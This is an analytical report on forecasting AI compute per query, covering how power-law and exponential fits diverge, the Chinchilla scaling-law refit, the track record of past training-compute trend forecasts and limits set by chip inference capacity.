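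The forecasts differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but halfway through the record the six curves lie between 2.9 and 5.2 times the starting value. A measurement of 3.8, accurate to within a factor of 1.35 either way, is compatible with all six. In the invented series, the yearly values of 3 and 6 fit best with a t0 a little over a year before the first point. If those two values were 28% and 23% lower, all four points would lie on an exponential. The two figures for OpenRouter's average reply differ by far more than those percentages.

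The curves differ mainly in how the growth rate changes during the record. On the first curve, the quantity grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the third, while on the hyperbola it grows 2.0-fold and 2.4-fold in those years. Detecting that difference requires comparing growth between years, and each year's growth is a ratio of two uncertain measurements.

A high R² doesn't help much in choosing between these curves. R² is the share of the variation around the average that a curve accounts for, so it compares the curve with a flat line, and almost any rising curve scores well on a series that rises tenfold. When we regress the logs of 1, 3, 6 and 10 on each of the six shapes, the power laws score 0.991, 0.999, 0.995 and 0.982, from the latest t0 to the earliest, the exponential 0.970 and the hyperbola 0.950. Even a straight line through the raw values has an R² of 0.98, and it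 projects growth of only about 2.5-fold.

The OpenRouter record has the same problem on a smaller scale. The average number of tokens in prompts and replies combined rose from about 2,000 in late 2023 to 5,400 in late 2025. Three curves that pass exactly through both endpoints give different forecasts for growth from late 2025 to late 2030. If t0 is the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, b is 0.90 and the average grows 2.4-fold. If t0 is the middle of 2020, around the release of GPT-3, b is 2.2 and the average grows 4.1-fold. An exponential gives twelvefold growth.

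### Errors in the exponent and the constant

An error in b alone changes a projection over a few years less than an error in t0 does. If each value in the invented series has a random error of about 20%, and t0 is fixed one year before the first point, the standard error of b is about 0.19. Changing b by two standard errors in either direction moves the five-year projection from 3.8-fold growth to as little as 2.8-fold or as much as 5.2-fold. Statistical software would report a range like this, but the range depends on t0 being correct. It excludes the 7.5-fold growth projected when t0 is set two years earlier.

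Both errors grow with the lead time. Over 34 years, the same error in b changes the projection by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. Moving t0 from one year before the first point to three years before raises the projection from 42-fold to almost 550-fold.

The additive constant has a similar effect to the starting date. Suppose t0 is still one year before the first point, but 0.5 of the first year's 1 unit was fixed overhead. The growing part then rose from 0.5 to 9.5, or 19-fold, which requires b = 2.12 and gives 5.4-fold growth in the total over the next five years. With an overhead of 0.9, b is 3.25 and the total grows 13-fold. A constant of −1 lowers b to 1.23 and the growth to 2.9-fold. Halfway through the record, these curves also lie between about 2.9 and 5.2 units. The forecast is therefore very uncertain if the overhead in early queries is unknown, even when t0 is right.

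### A degenerate fit in practice

Statisticians call a fit degenerate when very different combinations of parameters match the data almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had this problem when they fitted hyperbolic curves to population, world output and stock indices. Their data points were few and fluctuated widely, and they found direct fits "highly degenerate". The typical errors of many solutions differed by at most a few percent, too little to prefer one solution over another.

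They dealt with this by fixing the critical date, plotting the log of the data against the log of the time remaining, and reading the exponent from the slope. Each result is unique only for its chosen date, although they describe the results as reliable and unique. They repeated the population fit for critical dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The later date matched recent values better and early values worse, so the choice of date depended partly on which end of the record mattered more.

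When Johansen and Sornette let the critical date vary and added a constant, a change in the constant could offset a change in the exponent. The best fit to the logarithm of the Dow Jones index had a constant of −14, an exponent of −0.27 and a critical date of 2068. The best fit to the logarithm of the S&P index, which also tracks large American companies, had a constant of about 0, an exponent of −1.3 and a critical date of 2067. The dates are only a year apart, but one exponent is almost five times the other. Johansen and Sornette concluded that simple power-law fits to such noisy data don't locate the critical date reliably.

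### The Chinchilla refit

The best-documented fitting error in AI concerns a scaling law for training, not a curve in time. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is its number of training tokens. E is an additive constant, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The law is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained using its findings.

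Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart, reading each model's size and training computation from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Of the 245 models they recovered, they excluded five that had very little training data for their size and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

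| Parameter | Original estimate | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The refit makes B five times as large, but it also raises β and E, and the changes largely cancel within the range of the data. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the constant E and the data term add up to 2.00 with the original values and 2.01 with the refitted ones. With unlimited data, the sums would be 1.69 and 1.82.

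The refit is still clearly better, and the original has two known faults. First, the fitting software stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up, which made further improvements look negligible. The Chinchilla team confirmed this. Second, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is around 10^11, this small change in the exponent changes the data term by about 13%. The rounding accounts for most of the visible mismatch between the published law and the data.

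The early stop also produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. The best model size grows as the training computation raised to the power β/(α + β), and Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the original width. An interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their uncertainty by refitting resampled data, a standard method, but each refit also stopped near its starting point, so the estimates barely varied. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, have since extracted the chart's data with their own software and reproduced the correction to the interval.

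The errors affected the recommended amount of training data. At Chinchilla's scale, the original parameters imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, or 4.9 trillion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model. The refit implies about 20, or 1.4 trillion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at 20, in line with its other two methods, so the error didn't affect that model. For every thousandfold increase in computation, the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly doubles with the original exponent but falls by about 16% with the refitted one. Even the corrected fit gives a wide range, from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, for training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

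### Shifting the zero of a scaling law

A later test on the Chinchilla data shows almost exactly the same trade-off between offset and exponent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, added a constant to every model's parameter count and refitted the law. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, and the constants ranged from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million. The fitted α rose steadily with the constant, from 0.199 to 0.481. Adding a positive constant to N works like moving t0 to an earlier date, since both raise the starting value of the variable on the horizontal axis. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponent almost unchanged and mainly changed A.

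Such shifts can arise from ordinary decisions about what to count. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work where counting embedding parameters (which convert tokens into lists of numbers) raised the exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. Measuring query complexity involves similar decisions, such as whether to count a chatbot's standing instructions or the text it reads from a cache.

Schaeffer and colleagues also give reasons for confidence in the refitted law. The original paper's parameter counts can be read in ways that differ by up to 15.2%, but every reading leads to a ratio of about 20. Forecasts of query complexity are more vulnerable to a shift in the zero. The Chinchilla models vary several hundredfold in size, so a moderate shift matters only for the smallest. In a record that runs from one to four years after t0, moving t0 by a year affects every point.

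### What later work on scaling-law fits adds

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 fitted a power law or a similar formula, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 supplied the analysis code. Among the papers that stated the number of data points, most used fewer than 50 for each law. The survey found no consensus on how far such a law can be extended, and most papers didn't test theirs meaningfully. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) concludes from the Chinchilla refit that confidence intervals are wide when a formula is fitted to few data points, and applies this lesson to its own 47 experiments.

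Li and colleagues also refit the recovered Chinchilla data from different starting points. A search that began at the originally published values ended almost where it began, but a search from thousands of starting points found a better fit. A forecaster who starts a search from someone else's published exponent can therefore appear to confirm it.

Simpler methods can also introduce errors. Another of the three Chinchilla methods fits a parabola, rather than the full formula, to the losses at each level of computation and takes its lowest point as the best model size. Czech and colleagues showed that this can give the wrong constant even on noise-free artificial data, because the true curve isn't a parabola. When they applied it to data from Meta's Llama 3 models, it gave a recommended number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did.

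Mlodozeniec and Frei studied how much fitted curves can differ even when the search for the best fit works properly. On artificial data, they found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible. When the curves were extended to 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold. On four real datasets, the estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve differed by 14- to 146-fold. Part of this spread came from imperfect searches, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Comparing the curves by computation also makes the differences look large, because loss falls slowly with scale, so a small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in computation.

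Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all the near-best fits instead of a single curve. For a power law in time, a forecaster can do this by fitting the curve with a range of starting dates, t0. In the invented series, the fits with an R² of at least 0.98 have starting dates from about four months to twelve years before the first point, and they project 2.4- to 19-fold growth over five years. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and lowering it to 0.97 would include the exponential fit and more than double the top of the range.

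## The view that growth stays exponential, and the record of AI compute forecasts

To project an exponential curve, a forecaster needs only the present level and one growth rate, and doesn't have to choose a starting date. Researchers have fitted such curves to training compute, the computation used to build a model, since at least 2018, and several of their projections are now old enough to compare with the models that companies trained. Nobody has a comparable record for compute per query, so training compute is the closest available test of the method.

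### The case for a constant growth rate

People who expect exponential growth point first to how long training compute has already grown exponentially. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. (A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has over 1,000 citations or it set a record on a well-known test.) *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the rise for leading systems at 350 million-fold over 13 years, which works out to 4.5-fold a year. Compute kept rising over that period as the largest systems changed from image classifiers to game players to language models.

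The second argument is that the causes of growth compound. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Spending has kept rising so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the top companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only until they use a large share of that supply.

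Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that forecasters should start from a baseline of 4- to 5-fold growth a year, then adjust for possible bottlenecks or speed-ups. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend an exponential trend in AI capabilities to 2030 and suggest that society underestimates AI because people expect linear change. But they estimated all their doubling times by fitting exponentials, so their results can't show whether another curve would fit better.

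The causes behind the straight line are less regular than the line. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the 2010s, researchers first moved their training to graphics chips, then used tens of chips at once, and later found ways to use many more. People who expect exponential growth to continue can fairly say that a new source of growth appeared whenever an old one ran out, but the data give no reason why that should keep happening.

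In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value. They also warn that AI forecasting has too few predictions with known outcomes. Training compute is one of the few quantities for which we can compare forecasts with outcomes.

### Where the 3.4-month doubling time came from

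The best-known estimate appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* in May 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5-fold a year, which they rounded to ten. Their main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. That rise is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at 3.4 months each.

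Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways. The first method counts operations. AlexNet's training used 1.2 million images, passed over each 90 times, and needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and multiplying by three accounts for both computing the model's answer and calculating how to adjust its parameters. The total is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second method multiplies the hardware's top speed by the training time and the fraction of that speed assumed to be in use. AlexNet trained for five and a half days on two chips, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At an assumed 33% of top speed, this also gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

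The estimates in "AI and Compute" were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Even if the first estimate were three times too high and the last three times too low, or the reverse, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months. Measurement error therefore can't explain why later researchers got such different results.

The choice of systems matters much more. Amodei and Hernandez included well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and had enough published detail for an estimate. They listed some important results that used little compute separately. One of these was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training it took about a twenty-thousandth of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero a few months later. The 3.4-month figure describes the experiments that used the most compute in the period,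 and the last ones in the series used exceptionally large amounts.

Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that nobody should be confident it would stop soon. They also wrote that absolute limits were far away, since the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But $1 trillion is only 200,000 times $5 million. If compute grew tenfold a year, spending would rise by that factor in a little over five years, unless chips got much cheaper.

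Two months later, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last. He expected it to reach physical and financial limits within the decade, according to a later article from AI Impacts, the forecasting project that published his analysis.

### What happened after 2018

The trend broke sooner than that. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart. The compute used for the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

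A year later, in *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated what the 3.4-month trend would cost if it continued. The trendline passes 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2021, and a run of that size would have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. If the cost kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would pass the $3.5 billion price of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, in October 2022. It would pass the annual cost of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP, in October 2024, and the whole GDP of the United States in June 2026.

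Cheaper chips would hardly have delayed this. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of the largest run would still double about every four months and pass GDP in May 2027 instead. The supply of chips would have run out even earlier, because by December 2025 a single model on the trendline would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser note that a tenfold error in their estimate of the number of chips would move this date by only a year, because the trendline rises tenfold in about eleven months.

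Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. The table compares their trendline with the largest models that have public estimates. GPT-4 is OpenAI's 2023 model, Gemini Ultra is Google's, and Grok 4 is from Elon Musk's xAI. The trendline values after 2021 continue the 3.4-month doubling from their figure.

| Date | Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 3.4-month trendline (FLOP) | Trendline ÷ model |
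|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | about 5.5 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^27 | about 80 |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^28 | about 200 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^29 | about 1,000 |
| November 2026 | Grok 4 (largest known) | 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^31 | about 24,000 |

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full speed, it would take about 250 years to perform 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP. At Lohn and Musser's prices, the run would cost about $60 trillion.

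Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling time couldn't last, but readers who took their report as a forecast of small increases would have been badly wrong. They estimated that a language model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 4 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. Google passed that amount of compute with Gemini Ultra less than two years later. They put the cost of a model with 100 trillion parameters at over $2 billion, which at their prices buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used.

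### Two kinds of model in one trend

By early 2022, the published doubling times for the largest models ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) refitted the trend with a much larger dataset of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law (the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years). After 2010, compute doubled about every six months.

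Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a split that began in late 2015, when a few companies started training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other milestone systems. The first was DeepMind's AlphaGo. Training compute for regular-scale models kept doubling every five to six months, while for large-scale models it doubled only every nine to ten months. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero looks very steep because it includes the jump from the regular-scale group to the large-scale one. A line that starts at AlphaGo Zero stays within the large-scale group and looks nearly flat.

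The explanation accounts for both earlier findings, but it depends on a judgement about which models are large-scale. Sevilla and colleagues chose them by eye and then found a numerical threshold that reproduced the choice. Loosening the threshold raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 but lengthened their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The researchers say they are not confident in the distinction, and that a single trend that slowed after 2017 would also fit.

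Their results for different windows show how much the dates alone can change the slope. The values are doubling times in months.

| Models | AlexNet (Sept 2012) to AlphaZero (Dec 2017) | AlphaZero to Feb 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Large-scale (from late 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

In every row, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half, because each half has its own fitted line and the two lines don't meet. For all models together, the first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A single line fitted to both halves is therefore less steep than either. The same thing happens among the regular-scale models, so the AlphaGo systems can't be the only cause.

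A forecaster with five years of data from either half would have overestimated the long-run growth rate. Over another five years, a doubling time of 3.7 months gives growth of about 76,000-fold and one of 4.5 months gives about 10,000-fold, while the whole period's doubling time of 5.7 months gives about 1,500-fold.

### Frontier models and breakpoints

Two years later, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and a simpler definition of a frontier model, which was any model among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 under this definition. The earlier definition had given slower growth because it separated the large-scale models from the rest.

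Epoch AI then tested whether a single growth rate was enough. It compared a simple exponential with one whose growth rate changes once, one that also jumps at that break, and a hyperbola. It judged them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. For all notable models, no alternative was reliably better than the simple exponential, although Epoch AI couldn't rule out an acceleration. For frontier models, a break around 2018 fitted clearly better and the hyperbola fitted clearly worse.

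The growth rate after the break also depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Both used most of their compute to play games against themselves and generate training data, so Epoch AI preferred to leave them out.

| How Epoch AI fitted frontier models | Recent growth per year, AlphaGo systems included | Recent growth per year, AlphaGo systems excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
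| One change of slope | 3.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Change of slope and a jump | 4.4-fold | 4.8-fold |

Just two game-playing programs in the dataset lower the recent growth rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Over five years, the lowest rate in the table gives about 400-fold growth and the highest about 4,000-fold.

Epoch AI isn't sure why growth slowed. One plausible reason is that early experiments used little of the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers a follow-up to Lohn and Musser's report, also describes compute for the largest models as growing more slowly in the early 2020s than in the 2010s.

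Language models' compute grew quickly at first because it started from a low level. The compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Among the ten largest at any time, however, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. Someone who extended the 9.5-fold rate would have mistaken catching up for a lasting trend.

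Epoch AI didn't test a power law in time, which would describe a gradual slowdown without a break. A rough version can be calculated from frontier growth rates of 6.9-fold a year in the data from 2010 to mid-2020, centred on about 2015, and 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, centred on about 2021. Setting b/(t − t0) equal to the natural logarithm of each rate gives a starting date, t0, of around 1998 and an exponent, b, of about 34. On that curve, growth slows to about 3.2-fold a year by the end of 2026, and compute rises 200-fold over the next five years, compared with 1,300-fold at a constant 4.2-fold a year. The power law also implies growth of about 3.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2026, a little lower than Epoch AI's newest estimate, so recent data fit the exponential better. This evidence is weak because the newest estimate covers only language models.

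### Testing the rates against Grok 4

The next table compares the published rates by extending each one from the same model, GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020), to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Most of these rates described past growth and nobody offered them as forecasts, so the table tests how well they would have worked if someone had used them that way.

| Rate | Source and data window | Projection for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
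|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 8 × 10^28 | about 160 times too high |
| 6.9-fold a year | Epoch AI, frontier models, 2010–2020 | 6 × 10^27 | about 12 times too high |
| 4- to 5-fold a year | Epoch AI's baseline, 2010–2024 | 4 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 | between 0.7 and 2.3 times |
| Doubling every 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2012–2022 | 5 × 10^26 | about equal |
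| 3.2-fold a year | Epoch AI, notable models, 2010–2020 | 1.1 × 10^26 | about 4 times too low |
| Doubling every 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2 × 10^25 | about 23 times too low |
| Doubling every 24 months | Lyzhov's data, 2018–2020 | 2 × 10^24 | about 280 times too low |

Training compute kept growing exponentially, at a rate close to the one in the longest and broadest datasets. Rates from short windows or small groups of models were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time is the famous example of a rate that was too high, but extrapolating the near-standstill after AlphaGo Zero would have produced a forecast that was off by an even larger factor. The slow trend among large-scale models also predicted later growth poorly, although Sevilla and colleagues had good reasons for separating those models, and their explanation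 of the past may well be correct.

Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. Epoch AI showed that growth of 4- to 5-fold a year from GPT-3 gives roughly the right compute for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but it had used both models to estimate that rate. Its fairer test used only data from before GPT-3. Growth in that data was 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, which predicts between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The true value, probably about 2 × 10^25, is inside that range, but the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom for a forecast less than three years ahead.

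Grok 4 is a better test of the baseline because xAI released it a year after the data ended. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra at 4- to 5-fold growth a year gives 4.5 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26. This is a good result for a simple rule, but it covers only one model and a short lead time.

### The record in late 2026

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The compute used to train the five largest models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 over that time. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year and, in September 2026, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

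The known record has therefore stood for more than a year. Growth of fivefold a year since Grok 4 would have brought the largest run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Companies may have trained models of that size, but they no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a probable example. If that guess is right, the largest run has grown about 3.7-fold a year since GPT-3. If Grok 4 is still the largest, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year. Both rates are below Epoch AI's interval, but each is calculated from just two models, and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

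The largest model is also no longer reliably the best one. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5 six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies were putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to very large runs. Grok 4 was trained on a record amount of data, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A forecaster now has to decide whether "frontier" means the models with the most compute or the most capable ones. GPT-3 would have met both definitions in 2020, but in 2025 Grok 4 met the first and GPT-5 might have met the second.

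Two further exponential forecasts are still open. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass that level, in February 2025. This forecast could appear to fail just because companies stop publishing the details needed to estimate compute. CNAS (2024) projected that effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's level within the expected limits on cost and hardware. Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as extra computation, so scoring that forecast will require estimating algorithmic progress as well as FLOP.

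### Why compute per query may behave differently

Training compute and compute per query are measured in the same unit but depend on different decisions. A few companies choose how much to spend on their largest training runs, and each can double its budget in one decision. Many have spent more each time because larger runs produced better models. Average compute per query depends on what hundreds of millions of people ask for, so it doubles only if users change what they ask or providers do more work for each request. Providers, however, save money whenever they answer with less computation.

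Model size directly links training compute to the computation needed to produce each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, while producing a token in use takes about 2. If a developer increases parameters and training data in proportion, as the corrected Chinchilla fit roughly recommends, training compute grows as the square of the number of parameters. If training compute grows fivefold a year, parameters, and so the computation per token, grow only about 2.2-fold. Over five years, training compute would grow about 3,100-fold and the computation per token 56-fold.

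Even 56-fold is probably too high. Training compute can rise while the computation per token stays the same or falls, if developers build a mixture of experts or train a smaller model on more data to make it cheaper to run. The number of tokens per query can still rise for other reasons, but we can't infer how fast from the training trend.

Training forecasts also use a different statistic: they follow the largest models and leave out most of the rest, whereas an electricity forecast needs the mean over all queries. The trend among record-setters can be steeper than the trend in what people use, as with the image-recognition systems. A series of the longest agent tasks would have the same problem. The rapid rise in OpenRouter's average prompt length may also resemble the early growth of language models, since much of the rise came from the spread of programming.

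The measurements for queries are also much weaker. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero differ in training compute by a factor of 300,000, so a twofold error in either estimate hardly changes the growth rate. OpenRouter's average length for prompts and replies combined rose only 2.7-fold in two years, so with a twofold error in one endpoint, the true increase could be as small as 1.35-fold or as large as 5.4-fold.

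Even good data give poor forecasts when the window is that short. Using only models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, almost the same as the long-run rate. But the 90% interval ran from 1.5- to 11.8-fold a year. Over five years, those two rates would compound to about 8-fold and 230,000-fold.

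## The view that growth will slow

Computation per query could keep rising while its percentage growth falls each year. A power law with a starting date in the past behaves this way, as does an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off. The case for such a curve is that some recent growth came from one-time changes, and that the supply of chips limits the total computation available for queries.

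### Growth from a change in the mix

Reasoning models raised the average energy per query by turning some short answers into long ones. Suppose that all queries start at 0.31 Wh, and that each year another 10% of them become long reasoning queries at 3.91 Wh (both values are medians from Oviedo and colleagues' simulation). The average then rises by 0.36 Wh a year, which is growth of 116% in the first year, 54% in the second and 10% in the tenth. After that, every query is long and the average stops growing, at 12.6 times its starting value.

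Further growth would need longer answers, and users will wait only a limited time. In its model of inference capacity, Epoch AI assumes that people expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes 14 seconds, a 5,000-token reasoning answer takes over two minutes, and 500,000 tokens take about four hours. Waiting matters less for agents, which can work in the background and make several model calls at once.

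Budgets limit agents too. Epoch AI cites reports that some software engineers at Apple may use up to $300 of tokens a day. If an engineer costs the company $1,000 a day, spending could rise only about threefold before the tokens cost as much as the engineer. But as prices fall, the same budget buys more computation.

The weak point of this argument is that new kinds of query keep appearing. A forecaster who worked out the ceiling for chatbots in 2023 would have left out coding agents, which use hundreds of times as much energy per task as a short chat answer. The supply of chips, however, limits every kind of query.

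### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI's standard measure of capacity converts all AI chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, researchers use financial reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage to estimate how many chips of each type companies have sold. They then multiply each number by the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of the estimates' 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The count includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and it doesn't subtract retired ones.

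By this measure, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The stock of all chips sold so far grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The two rates should be close because recent chips make up most of the stock when sales grow this fast.

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve, since the chip also has to read each agent's long context from memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to account for this. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once if each has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and speed,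 the links between chips, and support for low-precision arithmetic.

Measured this way, the stock's capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Most of the difference from the 2.6-fold figure comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided about 73% of this agentic inference capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of peak computing power. One GB300, a recent Blackwell model, has eight times the agentic capacity of an H200 from the previous generation.

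The index describes what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI checked it with an open model, Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the calculated value. The growth rate is still right if all chips fall short by the same proportion, but usable capacity grew less than 4.6-fold if software for the newest chips is less mature than software for the old ones.

### What this leaves for each query

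The number of queries multiplied by the computation per query can't exceed inference capacity. If chips are already fully busy, the same limit applies to growth rates:

maximum growth per query = growth in inference capacity ÷ growth in number of queries

If the number of queries doubles every year, computation per query can grow at most 2.3-fold a year on the agentic measure (4.6 ÷ 2) and 1.3-fold on the peak-speed measure (2.6 ÷ 2). Over five years those rates compound to 64-fold and 3.7-fold. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year.

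| Growth in capacity per year | Five-year limit if queries grow 1.5-fold a year | If queries double every year | If queries triple every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold (agentic capacity) | 271-fold | 64-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 3.4-fold (model of fixed size) | 60-fold | 14-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2.6-fold (peak computing power) | 16-fold | 3.7-fold | falls by half |

The top row is too high for a five-year forecast in FLOP. The index counts requests of a standard size, so 64-fold growth means that each query could use 64 times as many of those requests. Chips whose peak speed has grown only 2.6-fold can serve 4.6 times as many requests by spending less time waiting for memory, or by using lower-precision arithmetic that the 8-bit measure doesn't count. If shorter waits had to supply the whole difference for five years, chips would have to use 17 times the share of their peak speed that they use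 now, which is impossible for any chip that already uses more than 6%.

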